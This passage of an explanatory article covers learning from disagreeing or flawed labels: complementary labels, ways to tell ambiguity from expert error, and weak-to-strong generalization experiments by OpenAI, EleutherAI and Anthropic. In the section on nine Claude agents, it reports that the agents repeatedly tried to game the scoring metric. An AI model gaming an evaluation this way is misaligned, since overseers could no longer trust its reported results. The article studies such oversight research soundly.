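With four possible answers, a model that avoids the ruled-out one on 90% of cases has an estimated accuracy of $3\times0.9-2=70\%$. However, matching the precision of $n$ ordinary labels takes $n\,(1+\frac{K-2}{A})$ complementary ones, which is about four times as many in this example and 71 times as many for 16 answers and a model that is right 20% of the time. With two answers, such as ADH and DCIS, ruling out one is the same as choosing the other, so the method adds nothing.

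No specialists took part in the experiments. Yin and colleagues generated the complementary labels from known answers, $K-1$ for each ordinary label. The table gives a language model's estimated accuracy, with the standard error in brackets. The last column combines the two estimates, weighted by their precision.

| Task | Ordinary labels | Complementary labels | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease category of medical abstracts | 70.4% (1.0) | 68.8% (1.1) | 69.7% (0.7) |
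| Industry of 496 company reports | 19.4% (7.1) | 10.8% (16.5) | 18.0% (6.5) |
| Industry of 3,269 company reports | 21.7% (2.9) | 26.6% (5.9) | 22.6% (2.6) |

Yin and colleagues also used complementary labels to guide two programs that search for better ways of combining language-model calls. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on science questions, mathematics and medical abstracts. However, they tried both $q$ and the corrected accuracy as the search score and reported whichever worked better. The two scores always rank systems in the same order, so part of the difference between their results may be luck.

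A complementary label can also train a model directly. If $\ell(j)$ is the loss for target answer $j$, the loss for a case where a specialist has ruled out $k$ is

$$\bar\ell(k)=\sum_j\ell(j)-(K-1)\,\ell(k)$$

With four answers, this amounts to a training target of −2 for the ruled-out answer and 1 for each of the others. The average target over the three wrong answers that specialists could rule out is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the rest, the same as an ordinary label. But with cross-entropy, a network can lower this loss without limit by pushing the ruled-out answer's probability towards zero, so it can easily overfit a small training set.

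The method assumes that specialists recognise every case in their own field. If they miss 30% of those cases and there are four possible answers, about 9% of the complementary labels rule out the right answer. The method then estimates an accuracy of only 66% for a model that surpasses the specialists and is right 90% of the time on every kind of case.

In training, the effect of a specialist's mistake depends on what the other specialists do. If the right specialist always fails to recognise a certain kind of case and the other three correctly reject it, each answer is ruled out equally often, so the average target is 25% for each and the model learns to give all four equal probability. But if one of the other three wrongly claims those cases, the average target is 100% for that specialist's answer, and the model learns the mistake with full confidence.

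## Telling an ambiguous question from an expert mistake

Competence weights, predicted votes and complementary labels are all ways to find the one right answer to a case, but some cases have no single right answer. When two of five pathologists dissent, either somebody has made a mistake or the question allows both answers, and a model needs a different training target in each situation.

### Where a 3–2 vote comes from

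On the invented panel, the chance of a 3–2 vote depends only on the probability $p$ that an expert gives the right answer. Adding the splits in which three experts are right to those in which two are right gives

$$10p^3(1-p)^2+10p^2(1-p)^3=10p^2(1-p)^2$$

The first term covers the cases where the majority is right, and it is a fraction $p$ of the total. In a 3–2 vote, the majority is therefore exactly as reliable as one expert, as if the other four votes had cancelled out.

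| Source of the split | Cases | Chance of a 3–2 vote | 3–2 votes | Share of all 3–2 votes | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 700 | 25.6% | 179 | 54% | 80% |
| Common misconception | 200 | 44.1% | 88 | 27% | 30% |
| No single right answer | 100 | 62.5% | 63 | 19% | – |
| All | 1,000 | 33.0% | 330 | 100% | 64% |

The last figure is $(179\times0.8+88\times0.3)/267$, since only 267 of these cases have a right answer.

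This breakdown cannot be determined from votes alone, however many cases the panel judges. If the 200 misleading cases were instead ambiguous, with 70% of experts preferring one of two defensible readings, all the vote counts would stay the same, but ambiguity would account for 46% of the 3–2 votes rather than 19%.

Four kinds of extra information can help. The table shows what one would hope to see from each.

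| Test | Independent error | Shared misconception | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same experts judge again | Some verdicts change | Verdicts stay the same | Verdicts mostly stay the same |
| Experts write reasons and check them later | The author rejects the reason | The author and many colleagues accept a bad reason | Colleagues accept reasons for both answers |
| Many more experts vote | The right answer pulls ahead | The wrong answer pulls ahead | The split persists |
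| Someone rewrites the question in two ways | Both versions get the same answer | Both versions get the same answer | The versions get different answers |

### Asking the same expert twice

An expert who misread a measurement may read it correctly a month later. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, use such changes to correct vote shares. They define a person's primary label as the one that person would give most often over many attentive judgments of the same case, without remembering earlier answers. If a person gives a different label with probability $p_{\text{flip}}$ and there are two possible answers, two judgments by that person disagree at the rate

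$$r=2p_{\text{flip}}(1-p_{\text{flip}}),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p_{\text{flip}}=\frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}$$

With $K$ possible answers, and flips equally likely to land on any other answer, an observed vote share $p(y)$ becomes

$$p^*(y)=\frac{p(y)-p_{\text{flip}}/(K-1)}{1-K\,p_{\text{flip}}/(K-1)}$$

Negative results count as zero.

The researchers applied this to 1.8 million online comments that crowd workers had rated as toxic or not, with about 100,000 repeated ratings. On comments that 55% to 60% of raters called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29% of the time, which implies a flip probability of 17.6%. The formula then turns a 60–40 vote into 65–35, so most of the disagreement remains. (The paper's worked example keeps noise as a separate category and lists 54% toxic, 28% not toxic and 18% noise, which is about the same ratio of toxic to not toxic.) On a set of web pages rated for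 adult content, the correction raised the share of labels that matched the most common answer only from 79.1% to 79.5%.

To check the correction, Gordon and colleagues took people who had rated the same comment at least three times and treated each person's most frequent answer as their primary label. The correction reduced the KL divergence between the label distribution and these answers from 0.66 to 0.38, so it removed only part of the noise.

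If the experts on the invented panel make new slips each time, a second round would change at least one verdict in 98% of the 3–2 votes that came from slips. The new majority would be right in 94% of them. But an expert with a misconception will probably repeat it, so the 88 misleading cases would look just like the 63 ambiguous ones. A changed verdict does not prove a mistake either, because, as Gordon and colleagues point out, a fact checker may lean one way or the other depending on which part of an article they focus on that day.

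*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) describes a correction that uses the overlap between annotators and cases to estimate how often annotators give a meaningless label. The correction allows only two simple patterns of noise, because a full table of error rates for each annotator could count real ambiguity as error. Dawid and Skene's method has this problem. It assigns a high error rate to a pathologist who consistently draws the boundary of DCIS in a different place from the others, even if that boundary is defensible.

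Trained raters can also change their standards over time. In *Let's agree to disagree* (Sudre, Gomez Anson and colleagues, 2019), six trained raters classified 2,202 small brain lesions on MRI scans. Results from a network that learned to predict each rater separately suggested that two were inconsistent, and both said they had undergone clinical retraining. When the researchers left these two out, the network predicted the panel's average verdict more accurately. But this also changed the average it had to predict, and the retraining may have made the two better raters.

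### Written reasons and a later check

Weber-Genzel and colleagues had four annotators, three of them master's students in computational linguistics, judge 500 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI. The annotators labeled whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. They could give a pair more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, each annotator saw all the labels and reasons without names and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if the annotators who chose it rejected every reason for it.

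| | Labels on the 500 pairs | Labels per pair | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Accepted by an author | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Accepted by most of the other three | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The authors withdrew 129 labels, or 15%, yet at least a quarter of the pairs kept more than one label. (The paper says that annotators identified errors on 37.6% of the pairs. Since only 129 labels disappeared, that figure probably counts every pair with a rejected reason, even where another reason saved the label.)

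In one example pair, the first sentence says that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second says that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators answered "neither", because the text gives no maximum price. One thought that the second sentence follows from the first, and one saw a contradiction. These last two later rejected their own reasons, leaving "neither" as the only answer. However, two of the three annotators who hadn't seen a contradiction accepted the reason given for one, so by their judgment the pair has two valid answers.

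The check depends on how strictly annotators judge their own labels. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed these data and found that a typical annotator rejected about 7% of their own labels. It estimates that an annotator one standard deviation stricter would reject 21%, and one standard deviation more lenient, 2%. Annotators could also have changed their minds after reading a persuasive but wrong reason. An expert who holds a misconception will keep approving the reason for it, and so will colleagues who share it.

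Chew and colleagues also tried to determine whether the four annotators were aiming at one truth or several. They modelled the chance that judge $k$ approves annotator $i$'s label on item $j$ as

$$\operatorname{logit}P(\text{approve})=\alpha+u_i+v_k+w_j+z_{ik}$$

Here $u_i$ measures how readily others approve the annotator's labels, $v_k$ how lenient the judge is, and $w_j$ how readily judges approve labels on the item. The term $z_{ik}$ is positive if this judge is especially inclined to approve this annotator's labels. If there is one shared truth, the item term should vary much more than the others, whereas if there are several truths, the annotator and pair terms should vary much more than the item term. The estimated variances were 0.94 for items, 1.16 for judges, 0.23 for pairs and 0.02 for annotators.

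Chew and colleagues conclude that the task is closer to having several truths, but these results do not fit their own description of such a task. Items varied four times as much as pairs, and the large variance among judges may only mean that some people approve more readily than others. The pairs also include each annotator judging their own labels, so part of the pair effect may come from people favouring their own reasons. The researchers warn that even clear camps would not prove that there are several truths, because members of a camp might share a faulty heuristic, or one camp might consist of specialists and the other of novices.

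Vote counts help to find errors, though less than the annotators' reasons do. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked 878 labels by how likely they were to be errors. When the labels with the fewest votes came first, the top 100 included 42 errors that the annotators themselves had admitted, compared with 15 expected by chance. Ranking by other annotators' opinions of the reasons found 47, and GPT-4, which also saw the reasons, found 46. Vote counts from 100 crowd workers found only 35, so a few trained annotators were more useful than a large crowd.

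### A hundred votes per case

A larger panel can show whether a close vote on a small panel merely reflects who happened to be on it. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) tested this with ChaosNLI in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. They selected sentence pairs whose leading answer had only three of five votes in two older collections, then collected 100 new labels per pair from screened crowd workers. The leading answer changed on 25% of pairs from one collection and 32% from the other, although the screening and new instructions may have caused some of the changes.

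In one example, three of the five original annotators thought that a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones must be listening to music. Of the 100 new workers, 93 said that this does not follow. In another, the question was whether a person gliding under a huge parachute was "falling to safety". The original annotators voted 3–2, and the new workers split 50–50. A 3–2 vote can therefore occur both when a clear majority of a larger group would choose the losing answer and when the larger group would be divided too.

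Nie and colleagues also had a separate group of 100 workers label a sample of the pairs. The two groups' most common answers matched on 94% of pairs from one collection and 86% from the other, so the divisions are mostly a stable feature of how such workers read these sentences. But a common misconception is also stable, since a second crowd would presumably also wrongly choose Philadelphia as the capital of Pennsylvania.

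If 100 experts voted on the invented panel's 3–2 cases, the majority would be right in nearly all of the 179 cases with slips, up from about 143. But it would choose the misconception in almost all of the 88 misleading cases, of which the small panel got about 26 right, so the total number of right answers would rise only from 170 to 179. The ambiguous cases would stand out because their votes would stay close to 50–50. However, if 70% of experts preferred one reading of an ambiguous case, its votes would still look exactly like those of a misleading one.

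### Rewriting the question

A question may be ambiguous because it leaves out a rule or a fact. One can test this by adding the missing part in more than one way. For example, one could give the pathologists who answered Ghofrani and colleagues' questionnaire the same description again, first telling them to apply the usual size criterion, and then telling them to treat the duct as part of the neighbouring DCIS. If most say ADH under one instruction and DCIS under the other, the original question was ambiguous because it did not specify the rule. If their answers don't depend on the instruction, the missing rule did not cause their disagreement.

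Adding a fact can help in the same way, but the kind of fact matters. If adding a missing measurement brings the panel to one answer, the case description was incomplete. If the panel agrees after someone explains what a feature means, the dissenters were probably mistaken, though the explanation may instead have persuaded everyone of something false.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) similarly calls disagreement noise if correcting mistakes or clarifying the task can resolve it, and signal if it comes from the annotators' own beliefs and experience. By this definition, disagreement caused by a missing size criterion is noise even though nobody has made a mistake.

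Clarification does not always produce agreement. Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which giving annotators a definition of hate speech did little to improve their agreement. Even when clarification does produce agreement, the labels can be no more useful than before. If every pathologist had to call borderline ducts ADH, they would all agree, but nobody would know any better which women needed treatment.

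### The dispute over signal and noise

Singh and colleagues defend the vote share as a target by arguing that persistent disagreement among experts often comes from ambiguity in the concept itself. They name toxicity, politeness, safety, preferences and natural language inference as suitable tasks. They cite ChaosNLI as evidence of disagreement among experts, although its labels came from crowd workers. Nie and colleagues make a better argument for their own task. They want models to capture the inferences people actually draw from ordinary language, so the models need to predict people's readings. A model that gives only the most common reading would misrepresent how people understand the sentence.

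Supporters of this approach, often called perspectivism, also want to preserve disagreement to bring out minority voices. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024), a position paper, mentions this reason but also examines the approach's assumptions about why people disagree. Whether to preserve disagreement affects evaluation too. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, describes accuracy against a single label as problematic for subjective or ambiguous tasks. On such tasks, a model can lose points for giving a defensible answer.

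The opposing view is that most disagreement is error that better instructions, training or review would remove. The sentence-pair experiments offer this view some support. In the study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, four annotators gave about 378 labels beyond one per pair. They withdrew roughly a third of these extra labels themselves, and their fellow annotators would have removed about three fifths. Anyone who had trained a model on all 878 labels as legitimate variation would have included many that the annotators themselves had withdrawn. But even the stricter check by fellow annotators left well over a hundred extra labels, so neither error nor legitimate variation explains all the disagreement on this task.

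The dispute depends largely on whether anything besides opinion could show that an answer is wrong. Follow-up can show whether a lesion becomes invasive within ten years. Experts may reasonably disagree beforehand because the slide contains too little information, but the right target is then the probability of invasion, not the share of experts who expect it. When the question is whether a comment is offensive, readers' reactions are most of what there is to know, so their distribution is a reasonable target. Distinguishing ADH from DCIS falls between these cases. A pathologist who misapplies a criterion makes a mistake, but two schools can each apply a different criterion consistently, and the question is then which criterion leads to better treatment.

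### Different targets for different splits

For an ambiguous case, the training target should keep the defensible answers. A soft label does this for a classifier but doesn't record why they differ. Someone who knows the missing condition can add it to the training data. A language model could learn to answer "DCIS if the abnormal area exceeds 2 mm or involves at least two duct spaces, otherwise ADH". For a classifier, one could add the criterion to the input and train on a single answer for each version of the input.

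When the answer depends on who is judging, Chew and colleagues recommend training on label distributions that depend on the rater or group of raters. They recommend consensus labels where there is one shared truth. *NUTMEG* (2025) estimates annotators' competence while keeping separate answers for different groups. It is meant for cases where older methods recover the majority group's answer but increasingly miss the minority's as the two groups diverge. Keeping the groups' answers separate also preserves any misconception specific to one group, so anyone doing this needs other evidence that both groups' answers are defensible.

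When experts split because some of them made a mistake, the model should be trained on one answer, even if the vote was close. Keeping 40% of the probability on an answer that came from a misread measurement teaches the model to expect an error that the expert would correct. But on the invented panel, the majority's answer is right in 80% of the 3–2 votes caused by slips and in only 30% of those caused by the misconception. If nobody has checked the experts' reasons or found other evidence, the original 60–40 vote share is a safer target than a confident label.

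A model can also decline to answer when a case looks disputed. Khurana and colleagues built a system that estimates how people would divide on a new case and withholds the model's answer if the model's probabilities are too far from that estimate. It did better than simpler abstention rules when trained on ChaosNLI, which has 100 votes per pair, and roughly as well as them on hate speech. The system can prevent confident answers where people are divided. But it would also withhold a correct answer from a model that had rejected a misconception shared by most of the panel, because that answer would be too far from human opinion.

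## Experiments with weak models supervising stronger ones

A model that rejects a misconception shared by most of its panel probably learned the right answer from something other than the panel's votes, possibly from earlier training. Large language models are first pretrained to predict huge amounts of text, then fine-tuned more briefly on a particular task. If pretraining has already given a model most of the relevant knowledge, the fine-tuning labels may only need to show it which question to answer.

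Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this idea at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. Since they had no such models, they used a small language model in place of the people and a large one in place of the more capable model. They trained the large model, the student, on labels from the small one, called a weak supervisor because it is less capable than the student. Weak-to-strong generalization means that the student does better than its supervisor.

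### Supervisor, student and ceiling

The researchers used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had taken about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. Each experiment had three steps:

- They fine-tuned a small model on half of the training cases, using the true labels. This weak supervisor then labelled the other half.
- They fine-tuned a large model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
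- They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on true labels. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of what the student could achieve with perfect supervision.

They then compared the three models on test cases with known answers, using a measure called performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

Suppose the supervisor is right on 76.9% of cases, like the majority vote of the invented panel. If the student is right on 86% and the ceiling is 95%, then

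$$\text{PGR}=\frac{86-76.9}{95-76.9}=\frac{9.1}{18.1}\approx0.50$$

A student's PGR is 0 if it matches its supervisor, 1 if it reaches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor.

A higher PGR does not always mean a more accurate student. In a side experiment, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an older image network, to label photographs for two stronger networks that had learned from unlabelled pictures. AlexNet was right on 56.6% of the test photographs. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 0.58. The other reached 64.2%, but its PGR was only 0.42 because its ceiling was 74.9%. PGR is also unstable when the ceiling is close to the supervisor's score. If they are two points apart, a one-point change in the student's score moves the PGR by 0.5.

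### Language questions, chess puzzles and preferences

The 2023 experiments covered three kinds of task. The 22 language tasks included questions about ethics, common sense and the sentiment of texts, all converted to a choice between two answers. In the chess puzzles, the model had to find the best move. In reward modelling, which companies use to train chatbots, it had to predict which of two chatbot replies a person had preferred. The table shows PGR after plain fine-tuning on the supervisor's labels.

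| Task | PGR | With a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 0.4 when supervisor and student are close in size | Falls |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Roughly constant |

Students beat their supervisors in almost every combination of task and model size, even though the loss rewards exact imitation. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data the students would imitate perfectly and PGR would be zero, but theirs made only a few passes through a limited dataset. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that repeated the experiment with openly available models, attributes the gain to the student's priors. The labels fit the supervisor's flawed rules better than the true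 ones, but pretraining has already given the student a stronger prior for the true rules. This is close to the advantage that Cunningham attributes to better priors.

Two further tests support the view that the labels mostly bring out knowledge the large model already has. On many of seven language tasks, the largest models did about as well from five correctly answered examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning on true labels. In the second test, a linear classifier trained with true labels on a frozen large model's internal representations was right on 72% of cases. When the model was first fine-tuned on the weak supervisor's labels, a classifier trained the same way was right on 78%, not far below the 82% from fine-tuning the whole model on true labels. The flawed labels had therefore made the right answers easier to extract from the model's representations.

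The chess results are less encouraging than a positive PGR suggests. The models had already seen games by strong players in pretraining, and could solve some puzzles without fine-tuning. In some cases, a large student trained by a much weaker supervisor did worse than the same model with no puzzle training. PGR can still be positive in these cases because it compares the trained student only with its supervisor and its ceiling. For example, suppose the supervisor solves 30% of puzzles, the student solves 50% before fine-tuning and 40% afterwards, and the ceiling is 70%. The PGR is 0.25, even though training on the supervisor's labels lowered the student's score by ten percentage points.

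In reward modelling, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without showing it which replies people had preferred, and then trained it on the supervisor's labels. The extra step raised PGR by about 0.1 to 0.2, even against a ceiling model that had received the same extra training. PGR reached 0.3 to 0.4 when they also stopped training at the best moment, but finding that moment requires true labels. Some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so the extra text may have carried information about what a good reply looks like.

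### A loss that lets the student disagree

To keep the student from copying its supervisor's errors, Burns and colleagues added a second part to the loss, which makes the student more confident in its own current answer. Let $w$ be the supervisor's soft label, $m$ the student's distribution and $\hat m$ the student's prediction turned into a definite answer. With $H$ for cross-entropy, target first, the auxiliary confidence loss is

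$$L=(1-\alpha)\,H(w,m)+\alpha\,H(\hat m,m)=H\big((1-\alpha)w+\alpha\hat m,\;m\big)$$

The second form shows that the student trains on a mixture of its supervisor's label and its own answer.

To get definite answers, the program ranks the cases in each batch by the probability the student gives to one of the two answers. It assigns that answer to the top half and the other answer to the rest. This assumes that both answers are equally common, which the researchers had arranged. The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

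Suppose the supervisor puts 70% on A, while the student leans towards B enough that the program records its answer as B. Plain training uses a target of 30% for B. With $\alpha=0.75$, the target for B is $0.25\times0.3+0.75=82.5\%$. Even if the supervisor were certain of A, the target would put 75% on B. For the largest students, then, the supervisor's labels have most of their influence early in training, before the student's own answers outweigh them.

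For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The improvement is smaller if measured from the figure in the paper's introduction, which says that plain training recovers about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervises GPT-4. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization*, a summary for general readers, says that GPT-4 trained in this way by a GPT-2-level supervisor typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which is still well below GPT-4's own level.

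The method does slightly worse than plain training for smaller students, and it can reduce accuracy on tasks where larger models do worse even with true labels. It is practical only when there are few possible answers, and OpenAI says it does not work on ChatGPT preference data. The loss also does not distinguish justified from unjustified confidence, so if a model had learned the panel's misconception from textbooks in pretraining, the extra term would strengthen that misconception.

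### Training through intermediate models

When the gap between supervisor and student is too wide, bootstrapping divides it into smaller steps. The weak supervisor trains a slightly larger model, which then labels new cases for a still larger one, and so on. Burns and colleagues tried this on chess, where plain training worked best across small gaps. They trained two intermediate models before the final student and used 50,000 new puzzles for each step.

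Bootstrapping raised PGR in chess, especially for the largest students. Accuracy kept rising as students grew, instead of levelling off as it did with plain training. But the gains on the language tasks were small, and there were none in reward modelling. This fits the earlier finding that PGR on those tasks did not fall as the gap widened, which left little for smaller steps to improve. Each intermediate model can also pass on its predecessor's errors along with its own.

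Most of the other methods the researchers tried helped little. Training only on the labels the supervisor was most confident about helped when the labels were around 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate. Neither rephrasing the questions nor limiting how far the student's weights could move helped.

### Tests with open models

EleutherAI used a model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. It used 25 language datasets and left out four on which every model was nearly perfect. The student did better than its supervisor on all 21 that remained. The basic result therefore does not depend on OpenAI's models or its private data.

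The confidence loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant ($p=0.135$). This is weak evidence against the loss, since OpenAI's results also show little effect for models of roughly these sizes. EleutherAI also had the trained student relabel its training cases, then trained a fresh copy of the large model on the new labels. Neither two rounds of this nor removing labels that seemed inconsistent with the student's representations improved results consistently. EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks.

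Later work has kept the basic design. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), for example, reuses OpenAI's code to have GPT-2 and a model with 1.8 billion parameters supervise one with 14 billion. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) trains models to follow human preferences. It finds larger gains when the supervisor and student are closer in size, as in the chess experiments, and when the student is larger.

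The weak model can also give criticism instead of labels. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), Phi-4-mini criticised the answers of a related model with 14 billion parameters, and the larger model trained on these critiques. Its success rate on an instruction-following test rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. But this compares the larger model with its own earlier performance, so it does not show how much of the gap to a performance ceiling the critiques closed.

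### Nine agents in April 2026

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, working with Anthropic, reported a much higher PGR in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise another with 4 billion. The task was again to predict which of two chat replies people prefer, and some of the test cases came from datasets not used for training. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best PGR was 0.23.

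They then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote programs, ran experiments and shared their findings in a forum. Each copy started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion. The best PGR was 0.97 after five days, 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 in costs. In a run without separate suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a PGR almost three times the human figure, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

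The 0.97 probably overstates how good the best method is. The agents could not see the test labels, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Picking the best of many scored attempts favours those that happen to suit this test set. The agents also repeatedly tried to game the metric, and Anthropic says it disqualified the entries where it detected this.

The researchers describe five of the agents' methods:

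| Method | Use of the supervisor's labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency probe with random search | To favour cases on which the student's internal representations agree with the label | 0.93 |
| Estimated error rates | To combine each label with the strong model's own opinion | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | To keep the half of the cases whose labels best fit the student's representations | 0.75 |
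| Confident cases first | To train on the supervisor's most confident half, then on everything | 0.68 |
| Learnability | To soften labels from which the student learns little | 0.62 |

The first method makes little use of the supervisor. Without using any labels, it searches the large model's internal representations for a pattern that gives opposite answers when the two replies swap places. Such a pattern might separate better replies from worse ones, but it does not show which side is better, so the program chooses the side that agrees with most of the supervisor's labels. It then trains the student mainly on cases where the pattern and the label agree. Next, it makes small random changes to the student and follows those that make its answers more confident and less dependent on the order of the replies. The final answer combines the predictions of 16 students trained in this way.

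The second method resembles that of Dawid and Skene, with the strong model's own opinion taking the place of the other experts. For a case $x$ with the supervisor's label $w$, the probability of answer $y$ is

$$P(y\mid w,x)\propto P(w\mid y,x)\,P(y\mid x)$$

One factor is the strong model's prediction before training. The other is the supervisor's reliability on similar cases, which the program estimates from signs such as the supervisor's confidence. The strong model trains on the combined probabilities, and the program then uses the model's new predictions to estimate those probabilities again.

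Suppose the strong model gives reply A a probability of 70%, and the supervisor chooses B. If the supervisor is right in 60% of such cases, the odds for A are $\frac{0.7}{0.3}\times\frac{0.4}{0.6}=1.56$, so A has a probability of 61%. If the supervisor is right in 80%, A falls to 37%. But if the strong model favors A by only 52 to 48, even the choice of the 60% supervisor raises B to 58%. The method can therefore correct the supervisor only where the strong model already gives another reply a fairly high probability, with good reason.

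### From chat replies to other tasks

Wen and colleagues tested two of the methods on new tasks, in which the models had to judge whether solutions to mathematics or programming problems were correct. They adjusted the settings but not the methods. Anthropic reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming, the latter about double the human baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 in mathematics but worsened results in programming. Wen and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on the strong model's untrained judgments, which were much poorer for programs than for mathematics.

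They also tried the second method in the table, which estimates error rates, on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, using Anthropic's own training system and preference data. The result improved by 0.5 points, which is within the range of chance. (Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the research post lists it at 0.78, well below the best method.) The model's initial preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels, as in the 52–48 example. Wen and colleagues suspect they asked for these preferences badly. They had the model choose A or B immediately and did not test whether it would judge better after reasoning about the replies.

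This was a single attempt with one method, so it doesn't show that such methods fail on large models. But the evidence for a PGR close to 1 still comes from only two small models, and no independent team appears to have reproduced the 0.97. That result still counts against EleutherAI's suggestion as a general rule, because on the chat task other ways of using the same weak labels recovered far more than plain training, although the agents chose them using test scores.

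In August 2026, Anthropic reported more success at full scale on a different problem. Claude Sonnet 5 designed additional training for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its usual alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of what Anthropic calls the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The winning solution used just over 2,000 training examples. The weaker model chose how to train the stronger one and could test the results, so the experiment provides little evidence about learning from a supervisor's flawed labels. In the accompanying paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a separate evaluator keeps the final test data away from the agents.

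### One supervisor and known answers

Unlike a panel of pathologists, a weak supervisor in these experiments is usually one model, and its soft label expresses that model's own uncertainty. A label of 60% DCIS does not show whether three of five experts would choose DCIS, let alone whether the other two noticed something or used a different criterion. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses several weak supervisors, but these are still models. Burns and colleagues also warn that future student models may copy human errors more easily than current ones copy small models' errors, and that the students in their experiments had probably seen good human answers to similar questions in pretraining.

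The experiments also depend on true labels at every stage. Burns and colleagues used them to train the supervisors, measure the ceilings and check their methods many times during development. But they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until later, which limits how far they could have fitted their methods to the test. In reward modelling, the "true" label is whichever reply a human labeller preferred, so a PGR of 1 would mean predicting people's preferences as well as the large model can, even where those preferences are mistaken.

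Nobody has such a ceiling for borderline breast lesions, and using the panel's majority label in place of the truth would penalise a student for being right where the majority is wrong. On the invented panel, a student that answered all 900 answerable cases correctly would match the majority on only 692 of them. It would therefore score 76.9% against the majority labels, while a program that counted the panel's votes would score 100%.

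## Which of a supervisor's errors the stronger model copies

A student model is trained to predict all of its supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones, and with unlimited data it would copy every error. In practice, students usually outperform their supervisors, so they must fail to copy some errors. Whether a model could surpass a panel of experts in the same way depends on which of the panel's errors it doesn't copy.

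### How much the students copied

Burns and colleagues tracked their students' true accuracy during training. In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, accuracy often rose and then fell well before the student had seen every training case once. The student could not have been memorising individual labels, because no case had been repeated yet. It was apparently learning the pattern behind the supervisor's mistakes and applying it to new cases. On the language tasks, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by 15 percentage points.

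The researchers also measured how often student and supervisor gave the same answer. With plain training, this agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is possible only if the student copies some mistakes. For tasks with two answers, let $a$ be the supervisor's accuracy, $c$ the share of its right answers that the student also gives, and $e$ the share of its wrong answers that the student copies. Then

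$$\text{accuracy}=ac+(1-a)(1-e),\qquad \text{agreement}=ac+(1-a)e$$

Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of cases, and the student keeps 95% of the right answers and copies 60% of the wrong ones. The student is right on 78.5% of cases and agrees with its supervisor on 84.5%. It beats the supervisor even though it repeats most of the supervisor's mistakes.

The student's accuracy minus its agreement with the supervisor is $(1-a)(1-2e)$, so accuracy exceeds agreement only if the student copies fewer than half of the supervisor's mistakes. With the auxiliary confidence loss, accuracy exceeded agreement in a handful of settings. The loss lowered agreement mainly on cases where the supervisor was wrong.

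Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, even with more capacity to fit them and no early stopping. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when fine-tuning data are limited. Earlier researchers had seen something similar when training one network to reproduce another's predictions.

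### Errors with and without a pattern

Burns and colleagues tested what makes an error easy to copy by building supervisors whose errors they controlled. The supervisors and the student were linear classifiers trained on one language model's internal representation of science questions. Each supervisor used only some of the features in this representation, while the student used all of them and so could reproduce any supervisor exactly. In a second version, the researchers flipped true labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the supervisors'. In a third, they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features.

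| Errors in the labels | Accuracy of the student |
|---|---|
| Follow a rule that the student can represent | Little better than the supervisor's |
| Random | Much better than the labels' |
| Both | Close to the supervisor's before the random flips |

The last row is closest to an expert panel, whose verdicts contain both random slips and consistent misunderstandings. The student removed the random errors but kept the consistent ones.

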